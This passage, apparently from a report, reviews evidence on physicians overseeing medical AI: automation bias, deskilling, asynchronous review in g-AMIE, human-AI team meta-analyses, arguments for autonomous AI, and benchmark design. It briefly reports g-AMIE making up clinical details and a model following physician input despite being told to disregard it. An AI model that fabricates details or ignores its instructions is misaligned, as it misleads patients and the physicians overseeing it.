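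Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses from an LLM followed its wrong first choice in 63 to 80 percent of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so the reader chooses among its entries and stops looking for others. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon, but a list from an LLM may have the opposite effect.

Physicians may also become less watchful as errors become rarer. A physician who has approved 200 renewals without finding a mistake has little reason to expect one in the next. The experiments above hardly test this, because their error rates were higher than a clinic would tolerate. Half of the recommendations were flawed in one group of the Pakistani trial, and 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong in the mammogram study. If people miss rare errors more often than common ones, as the evidence on human inspectors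 suggests, these experiments overstate the share of errors that physicians would catch in a hospital with a good system.

The closest clinical evidence concerns warnings. Sebin and Sebin cite studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the alerts were repeated, and endoscopists responded less to an AI's prompts over a series of procedures. These clinicians were ignoring AI, while a physician who approves every renewal is accepting it, but repetition probably reduces attention to each output in both cases.

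Time pressure is the most obvious explanation for missed errors, but one of the least tested. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. A physician with forty renewals to confirm between appointments may have a few seconds for each, which isn't enough to open a scanned letter. None of the trials described here varied the time available, so they don't show how much the catch rate falls when physicians have one minute per case instead of ten. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were associated with self-reported major errors, but making a serious error can also contribute to burnout.

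Overriding an output also burdens the physician more than accepting it, as the paperwork and legal risk in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example illustrate. Under time pressure, these burdens make her more likely to accept the output even when she has doubts.

### Rejecting good advice

Physicians also reject advice that is right. In the radiology experiment, they rejected between 6 and 25 percent of the LLM's correct diagnoses, and each of these false overrides replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong or less accurate one. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, a false override rate of even 6 percent would produce 57 new errors in every 1,000 cases, more than the 50 that the AI made. A course meant to reduce automation bias could therefore do harm by increasing false overrides if it simply taught physicians to distrust an AI that was usually right.

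Repeated false alarms give physicians a good reason to ignore warnings. If 19 of 20 potassium alerts are false, a physician who dismisses all 20 saves time and is right 19 times, but she also dismisses the one that mattered. Telling her to take alerts more seriously will not help much unless the alerts become more accurate.

### Whether physicians lose the skill to catch errors

A physician can catch an AI's mistake only if she can still do enough of the task herself. If relying on AI weakens this ability (deskilling), physicians will later catch a smaller share of errors than a hospital measures in the first month.

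The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

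*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021, as part of a trial that used it on some days and not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

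This was an observational comparison of two periods. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the adenoma detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower in the second period. The reasons for the examinations also changed somewhat, and no reason was recorded in more than a third of cases.

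Workload is a more serious objection. There were 795 eligible examinations before the AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI, even excluding the first 100 at each centre. The same doctors were evidently much busier, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths whatever software they use. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination did not change. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to the software's help and looked less carefully on days without it. That would still make them worse at finding what the software missed, but it would be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

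A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which tracks the adenoma detection rate. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 percent before AI to 39.5 percent with it, and was 36.3 percent afterwards. The difference between 31.9 and 36.3 percent almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had performed the examinations.

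The Norwegian study was prospective and much larger, and its doctors completed the AI period before working without AI again. But it does not rule out a loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so the results provide little evidence about them.

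Some evidence suggests that doctors can learn from AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings a "reassuring signal". In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study compared only six endoscopists. Deskilling is therefore a real possibility but not an established effect, and these studies all concern one visual task. Nobody has comparable figures for physicians who spend years approving an LLM's diagnoses.

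Even a moderate loss of skill would make review less useful. Suppose the earlier physician, who catches 50 percent of errors and spoils 3 percent of correct outputs, became a quarter worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, as measured by *d′*. If she still spoiled 3 percent, she would catch only about 32 percent of errors. The break-even error rate, above which the AI makes enough errors to justify her review, would rise from 5.7 to 8.6 percent. If the AI improved during the same years, its error rate would be more likely to fall below that threshold.

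A hospital that uses AI for every patient might not notice a decline in its doctors' unaided performance, because detection rates can stay high with the AI's help. The decline shows only when the software fails or someone tests the doctors without it. The Polish researchers could look for a decline only because the trial switched the AI off on some days.

### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

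Defenders of review can reply that these experiments tested physicians under poor conditions and that physicians would do better under good ones. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set out four such conditions in a commentary summarized in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene.

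In the lisinopril example, the physician has to know that the software does not read scanned pages. She also needs a minute or two to open the cardiologist's letter, the authority to refuse the renewal without asking a manager, and a button that holds the prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. If any of these is missing, the patient may get the drug without the blood test. The list is therefore a good way to identify review that cannot work.

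It's less clear that meeting the conditions makes review work well. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and more than ten minutes per case, and were completely free to reject the advice or use other sources, yet those who received flawed advice still did much worse. They may not have known about the particular errors that ChatGPT makes, which a general course does not teach. The four conditions are a proposal, and the Duke page describes no trial showing that hospitals that met them caught more errors than those that did not.

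### Warning the reviewer

A more specific remedy is to tell physicians which outputs to distrust. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a second trial similar to the first. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three LLMs from different families.

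The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. This is the best evidence that changing how AI advice is presented can help physicians resist its errors. But the outcome was an overall reasoning score, so it does not show whether physicians caught more errors or overrode correct advice less often. The trial also cannot show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light raised the scores.

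The result may also overstate how well the method works. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so other LLMs had a good chance of spotting them. Real errors are harder to catch, because different LLMs often make the same mistake. If all three rating models shared the error, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and would probably trust it more than if there were no light.

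The evidence that explanations help physicians catch AI errors is weaker. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from these errors in the *JAMA* trial. Step-by-step reasoning looked better in the radiology experiment, but GPT-4 made errors in only four of that group's 20 cases. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the forms of advice were all correct or all incorrect, its advantage was no longer significant. Sebin and Sebin also mention a method that reduces automation bias by withholding some of the AI's recommendations, so the physician decides those cases alone.

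### Recording the physician's judgment first

Another common proposal is to have physicians write down their own answer before they see the AI's. This keeps them from simply adopting the AI's answer and makes any disagreement visible. Amoei and colleagues recommend this but have not tested it in a working clinic.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared physicians who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own with physicians who saw it afterward. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered with ordinary resources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise those answers after reading its response. In both groups, the AI could also compare the two analyses and critique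 each diagnosis.

Physicians scored 75 percent with ordinary resources alone, 82 percent when the AI answered second and 85 percent when it answered first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but the trial was large enough to detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would affect a patient most, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second.

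This is weak evidence against having the physician answer first, because the AI scored 87 percent by itself, so physicians who relied on it more would usually do better. The experiment included no planted errors to test what happens when physicians defer to a wrong answer, so it compares how useful the two orders are but provides little evidence about how often physicians catch errors in each. Spitzer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians much more before they had formed a hypothesis than after, so a physician who commits to a diagnosis first may be more resistant to good advice as well as bad.

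If physicians record their answers before seeing the AI's response, a hospital can count how often those answers improve or worsen afterward, which it cannot do if it stores only the final decision. Everett and colleagues recorded physicians' original answers and found that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases after the AI's response and fell in 8 percent.

The order can also affect the AI's answers. The model repeated all of the physician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second. Its recommended next steps also overlapped completely with the physician's in 52 percent of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 24 percent when it answered first. It had been instructed to disregard the physician's input but still followed it at times. The obvious precaution is to record the physician's answer but give the model only the case.

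Recording a judgment first also takes time, since the physician has to read the patient's record herself. And asking people to think harder does not always help. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing, techniques that make people stop and reconsider a first impression, did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. The trial did not involve AI, but its result is a reason to test such techniques before relying on them.

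### g-AMIE and asynchronous oversight

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a medical chatbot that Google researchers designed around later review by a physician. It runs on the LLM Gemini 2.0 Flash and interviews a patient by text, but may not offer a diagnosis or treatment plan. A second AI component checks each reply and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice. A third writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

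A physician later reads the note beside the full transcript. She can edit any part of the note before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. Google calls this form of routine review asynchronous oversight, because the physician does not have to be present during the interview.

Actors played patients in 60 scripted scenarios to test g-AMIE. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold medical advice and write up the case for review. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Independent physicians rated the notes as they stood before and after the review.

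g-AMIE did better than both human groups on most measures. The reviewing physicians sent its message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3 percent of scenarios, compared with 80 percent for the early-career physicians. The independent raters judged the overall quality of the reviewed result favourably in 68.3 percent of g-AMIE's cases, 35 percent of the physicians' and 43.3 percent of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 percent less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study.

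The review did not reliably improve the AI's work. Independent raters judged that the reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. The same reviewers improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. They therefore helped more often when the original work was worse, as expected, because a second check can fix more when there are more errors. Vedadi and colleagues note that regression towards the mean could explain part of this, because a very good note has more room to get worse than to get better.

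The edits did some good that this count leaves out. Reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and their changes improved its follow-up recommendations but generally worsened its choice of tests. They often added advice to seek more urgent care. Such a change may barely raise an average quality rating, even though it could save a life in a rare case, and 60 scenarios are too few to show how often that would happen. The reviewers and raters may also have judged the notes by different standards, since some edits were for billing or for the next doctor. None of the reviewers had special training for the task, and practice might improve their results.

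The comparison with human clinicians has other limits. The clinicians had no practice interviewing patients by text while withholding advice, so the study probably underestimated their abilities, according to the paper. Actors with a script and a known diagnosis are also easier to interview than real patients, who may forget a drug or mention an important symptom last. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

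A reviewer who reads the case later also depends on what the AI asked. g-AMIE covered 64.2 percent of the warning symptoms the scenario writers had listed, more than either human group. Good clinicians would not ask about all of them, but if an omitted question mattered, the reviewer could get the answer only by sending the patient to a follow-up consultation. In interviews, the reviewing physicians said they wanted more flexible ways to escalate care and contact the patient directly. A short question to the patient, such as whether another doctor has recently prescribed anything new, could reveal an error that the reviewer could not find in the transcript.

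## How AI alone compares with physicians and with physicians using AI

In the g-AMIE study, physicians' edits made the AI's diagnoses worse more often than better. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla expect this to become the usual result of physician review. In their August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they argue that AI alone will probably give better care than physicians with or without AI, at least in the parts of medicine that consist of thinking.

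They claim that LLMs already rival or outperform licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because AI keeps improving while physicians who rely on it may lose skill. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than a person alone, it is better than the two together, so having a physician correct the AI's errors would lower the quality of care. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

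The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and the American College of Physicians wants AI to keep to a supporting role. The "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics is the expectation that a human and a computer together outperform either alone. According to BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), studies in which AI alone outperforms people with access to the same AI contradict that theorem.

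Emanuel and his co-authors give two reasons why a physician might worsen the results of a more accurate AI. One is deskilling, for which the evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. The other is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they cite research in which about 75 percent of studies found this tendency, most strongly among highly trained experts.

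The argument depends much more on algorithm aversion than on automation bias, because a physician who accepts everything the AI proposes gives patients the same care as the AI alone, but later and at greater cost.

They also compare medicine with chess. The computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers. But in chess the person and the computer both see the whole board, whereas a physician may know something about the patient that the AI doesn't. She can then correct the AI even if she reasons less well.

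Two of the four people who wrote the essay have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. The AMA also has an interest, since it represents physicians, whose work the software would take over.

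These interests are a reason to check how the four chose their evidence. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the four dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they rely on results from GPT-4 and o1-preview, which are also outdated. There is some justification for this, because if an old model beat physicians, a newer one probably would too, whereas an old model's failure is weak evidence about newer models. But counting favourable results from models of any age while counting unfavourable results only from recent models will let lucky results in AI's favour accumulate.

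In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, instead expressed doubt that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. Much of a physician's work does lie outside the five tasks, but the review rules apply to AI outputs such as diagnoses and prescriptions, so the case for the rules must also hold within those tasks.

### Teams of people and AI

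The claim that adding a physician worsens the results of an AI that outperforms physicians rests mainly on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). It covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, at least 20 of them medical. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a normal curve, a *g* of 0.5 means the average score in the better group is higher than about 69 percent of scores in the other.

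| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but where the AI alone was better than people alone, leaving the task to the AI would have worked better still. In two of the experiments in the collection, the AI was 73 percent accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI. They identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. Compared with accepting the AI's answers, having people use the AI led to 4 more errors per 100 hotel reviews and 17 fewer per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues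 suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

This pattern is a tendency across experiments, and results varied widely. Experiments with a strong AI may have differed from the others in ways besides the AI's strength. Comparing the team with whichever did better alone also biases the result slightly against the team, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck.

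The pattern also describes average performance on a whole task, and a physician who is worse than the AI on average may still be better at some kinds of cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Those teams did slightly better than either people or AI alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

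*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis of generative AI that AI agents carry out and update. Its October 2026 edition covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Teams of people and AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the task did better, though that analysis was exploratory.

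The second of these averages uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the human checks covered just 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments, mostly with different kinds of AI, showed the same pattern.

Clinical studies give Emanuel's argument less support. In 2025, Liu and colleagues (a different Liu from the one who proposed the five-level scale) reviewed 52 of these studies and found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone, according to Medical Economics. This gives reason to doubt that physicians add accuracy, but Emanuel and his co-authors need the stronger finding that physicians reduce it.

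*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes another result of the same review, that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed work over to the other. Routine physician review usually resembles a handover, since the physician receives finished work.

Many studies leave out the AI-only comparison. A meta-analysis by Feuerriegel and co-authors covers 15 studies in which 498 physicians diagnosed cases with or without an LLM. The LLM improved their accuracy modestly (*g* = 0.20). *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits from human-AI teams, although the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently. Such results are a good reason to give physicians AI, but they don't show whether a physician should check a system that could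 act alone.

### Choosing to use AI and having to review it

None of these averages measures the effect of required review. In many LLM trials, physicians wrote their own answers after consulting the AI as much or as little as they liked, so those who ignored it were judged on their own work. Under routine review, the AI's answer takes effect unless the physician changes it, so an inattentive physician lets it through unchanged.

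The results can depend heavily on what happens when physicians don't consider the AI's answer. Suppose physicians alone are wrong in 25 percent of cases and the AI alone in 10 percent. Physicians using the AI consider its answer in half of the cases, and are wrong in 12 percent of those because they reject some good advice. If they are free to ignore the AI and decide the other half on their own, they are wrong in 25 percent of those cases and 18.5 percent overall. If they instead review the AI's answers and approve the other half unread, they are wrong in 10 percent of those cases and 11 percent overall. The AI alone is wrong less often in both arrangements, by 8.5 percentage points in the first and 1 point in the second.

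GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic score of 92 percent, compared with 76 percent for physicians using it, a result epocrates calls stark. The figures come from 50 generalist physicians and six written cases. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reports that physicians without GPT-4 scored 74 percent in the same experiment. Access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores, so most of the 16-point gap probably doesn't come from physicians overriding good advice.

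In a similar experiment on treatment decisions, physicians using GPT-4 scored 41 percent, compared with 34 percent for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 42 percent, almost the same as physicians using it.

Trials that let physicians choose when to consult the AI can also make required review look better than it is. Physicians in these trials may consult the AI mainly when they need help, whereas required review also includes cases where the AI is right and any change the physician makes does harm.

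The 106 experiments resemble required review more closely, because in over 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. But many participants were students or paid online workers, and the average scores give little weight to the rare, severe errors that physician review is mainly meant to catch.

### NOHARM and the severity of errors

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; revised mid-2026) presents NOHARM, a benchmark of medical advice that grades errors by severity. It contains 100 cases from ten specialties, based on electronic consultations at Stanford, with details altered to protect the patients. In these consultations, a primary care physician writes to a specialist about a patient, and the specialist answers from the record. Each case also has ten variants with changes that should not affect the advice, such as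 an extra item of medical history.

Eight LLMs proposed good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case, and physicians reduced these to 4,249 distinct options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every option. They judged whether its benefits outweighed its harms, and how badly a patient could be harmed if a doctor wrongly took or wrongly omitted the action. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Software compared each AI system's advice with these ratings, and its judgments matched physicians' judgments about as closely as physicians' judgments matched one another.

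Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent LLMs and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. Even the worst system was therefore safer than doing nothing, which matters where patients wait months for a specialist. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Every system gave worse advice on variants of the cases than on the originals.

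The range also shows how much the value of review depends on the system. Suppose a physician catches half of the severe errors. Her review then reduces the total only if she introduces a severe error into fewer than about 16 percent of the cases that had none with the worst system, or about 1.5 percent with the best.

Physicians may catch fewer than half of the errors, because more than 80 percent of the severe ones were omissions. A physician can look up a dose that seems high, but to notice a missing test, she has to work out for herself what the plan should contain, which may take nearly as long as writing one.

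Wu and colleagues point out that the percentages do not measure rates of harm in real care. The grading software was strict and could count an action as omitted if the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might handle without being told. The raters mostly worked in academic centres, where doctors may order more tests than elsewhere.

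Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote management plans for six of the cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial AI tools. The same software scored the plans, giving severe errors 24 times the weight of mild ones.

Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but lower than frontier LLMs alone. Some never consulted the AI. Those who did sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Physicians who used AI did much better than those who didn't, though the two groups may have differed in skill or had cases of different difficulty. Because physicians could choose whether and how to use the AI, the study is better evidence about how much ignoring AI hurts performance than about the effect of reviewing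 its work.

The physicians also thought of things that the AI had missed. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. Combining the lists requires no judgment about which recommendations are good. It works because most of the serious errors are omissions, and a second list can supply what the first left out. A physician who adds what is missing may therefore be more useful than one who looks for recommendations to remove.

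However, the merged plans were hypothetical and might call for more tests and visits, whose cost the raters ignored. They also outperformed only the answers that GPT-5.4 gave to the physicians' brief questions. The best model, given the whole case and careful instructions, would be harder to outperform.

Wu and colleagues also had AI models check AI answers. In some arrangements a model revised its own answer, in others a second model revised it, and in others one model combined several independent answers. Checking helped when a strong model produced the final answer, but a poorly chosen combination could give worse advice than a single model. Review by a different model scored an average of 2.6 points higher than self-review. This fits the earlier evidence on shared errors, since a model is likely to miss its own mistakes a second time.

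### Physicians who improved the AI's answers

Lam and colleagues (*Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) found one way physicians can make AI more accurate. They gave five LLMs 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital and asked resident physicians, who are still in specialist training, to list possible diagnoses. When the models also received the pooled lists of several residents, they ranked the correct diagnosis first more often and left it out less often. The residents also improved after seeing the list from OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the five models.

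A list from a single resident sometimes helped a model and sometimes made it worse. Only the pooled lists helped consistently, perhaps because when one resident misses a diagnosis, another usually catches it. The study was small, but its results are consistent with the larger comparison by Zöller and colleagues, in which groups of physicians supplied many diagnoses that the models had missed.

This is a counterexample to any general claim that physicians worsen AI's performance. But it offers little support for routine review, because the residents contributed ideas before the AI gave its final answer and none of them could overrule it. Asking several physicians about every case would also cost far more than asking one to approve the result, so a hospital might reserve this approach for difficult or dangerous cases.

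### Where AI alone has led

Emanuel and his co-authors say that AI must be consistently better before a physician becomes a hindrance. The table gives the main results from their essay for each of the five tasks, as Medical Economics and epocrates report them.

| Task | AI system and cases | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out a patient's complaints | Google's AMIE, 159 simulated consultations | 97% rated favourably | 50% |
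| Diagnosis | OpenAI's o3, 377 complex cases | 60% correct with the first diagnosis | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases |
| Choosing tests | Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, 56 difficult cases | About four times as many correct diagnoses, with 19.1% lower costs | No colleagues, textbooks or internet |
| Treatment | Google's AMIE, simulated consultations | 90% appropriate | 37% |
| Managing chronic disease | A voice assistant that adjusts insulin, patients with type 2 diabetes | 15 days to the best dose | More than 56 days |

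These differences are large, and ordinary scoring uncertainty is unlikely to explain all of them. But the conditions of several comparisons favoured the AI. Physicians in the Microsoft study could not look anything up, although they would in a clinic. Most doctors rarely see cases like the complex ones tested, so a generalist's low score on them is poor evidence about her ordinary work. Only the insulin result comes from a trial with patients, and it concerns one narrow decision.

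The best evidence from real records comes from an emergency department in Boston. Brodeur and colleagues took 76 randomly selected cases and asked o1 and two experienced physicians for possible diagnoses at three points: on arrival, after a doctor had seen the patient, and on admission. Two other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had written them. They could seldom guess the source, and in more than four-fifths of cases they said they couldn't tell. The final paper appeared in *Science* in April 2026.

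According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one on arrival in 67.1 percent of cases, against 55.3 and 50.0 percent for the two physicians. That is 51 cases against 42 and 38. The preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, with 79 cases, shows the lead shrinking as information accumulates:

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
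|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After a doctor had seen the patient | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

By the time patients were admitted to the hospital, o1 was only 3.8 percentage points ahead of the better physician, a difference of three patients. Two physicians are also a small sample. However, o1 dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

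Brodeur and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, since emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go. A correct list of diagnoses helps with those decisions but isn't enough to make them. The *Science* study separately tested decisions about treatment and care, though on only five written cases. The median score was 89 percent for o1-preview and 34 percent for physicians with ordinary resources.

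Adam Rodman, a senior author of both the *Science* paper and NOHARM, rejects using these results to remove doctors. He told Harvard Magazine, in *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, that the results do not support companies that want to minimize clinical supervision. He said in an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that LLMs are good at interpreting information a physician has gathered, or at questioning a patient, but poor at the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient or calling other people.

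A reader's comment under Prasad's essay takes this objection further, arguing that in studies where AI performs better, someone has usually assembled and checked the case beforehand, so the "AI alone" result partly reflects that person's work. This may also explain why physicians add so little in such studies, since a case without false or missing facts gives them less to correct. The emergency records were less orderly than a case written for a study, but doctors and nurses had still examined the patients and recorded what they found.

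AI alone has therefore led most clearly in diagnosing and planning treatment from written cases, and in text consultations with actors playing patients. Its lead has been smaller in diagnosis from real emergency records. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where they say AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. They also acknowledge studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that medicine's long experience of measuring quality, including patient outcomes, is a reason for caution.

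None of these comparisons covers the lisinopril renewal, because the software was missing a letter, not medical knowledge. A physician who reads the letter can correct that error even if the AI is much better than she is at diagnosis.

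## What benchmark scores and robustness tests can show

Most comparisons between AI and physicians rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of medical problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Researchers can run dozens of systems through a benchmark in a few days. But a hospital considering dropping routine physician review needs to know how a system will do with its own patients, and a high score is good evidence of that only if the benchmark resembles the work the system would do there.

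### From exam questions to rubrics

The simplest medical benchmarks are licensing exams. MedQA, the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions that each describe a patient. A human needs to answer about 60 percent correctly to pass. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company's model, Darwin, scored 100 percent.

Doctors don't get a list of possible answers when they see a patient, so newer benchmarks require answers in free text. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, most of them written by models. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for a good reply. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria and involved 262 physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each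 criterion carries positive or negative points and that a grader marks it as met or not met. The grader is an LLM, GPT-4.1. A reply's score is the sum of its points divided by the maximum it could have earned.

Suppose the patient who takes lisinopril and spironolactone asks a chatbot how to lower her blood pressure further. The table shows two replies and their scores on an invented rubric.

| Criterion | Points | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
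|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to have a potassium test soon | +10 | Met | Met |
| Asks what other medicines she takes | +7 | Met | Met |
| Explains that both drugs raise potassium | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Names symptoms that need emergency care | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a salt substitute made of potassium | −8 | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | | **22/30, or 73%** | **20/30, or 67%** |

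On HealthBench, a reply that could kill a patient can score higher than a safer one, because points for thoroughness can make up for a dangerous recommendation. *ClinConsensus* calls this scoring "compensatory". Its own test gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of its 30 criteria. This penalizes incomplete answers, but a long answer that meets enough criteria would still pass even with one lethal sentence. PhysicianBench, which tests AI in a simulated record system, is stricter and counts a case as a success only if the AI gets every step right.

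### Where current models stand

Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *InclusionMed*, collected 388 medical benchmarks, ran eight of the most promising ones, and then dropped four of those eight. On three tests of medical knowledge, the top three models all scored at least 85 out of 100. On HealthBench, eight models of very different ability scored too close together to tell apart.

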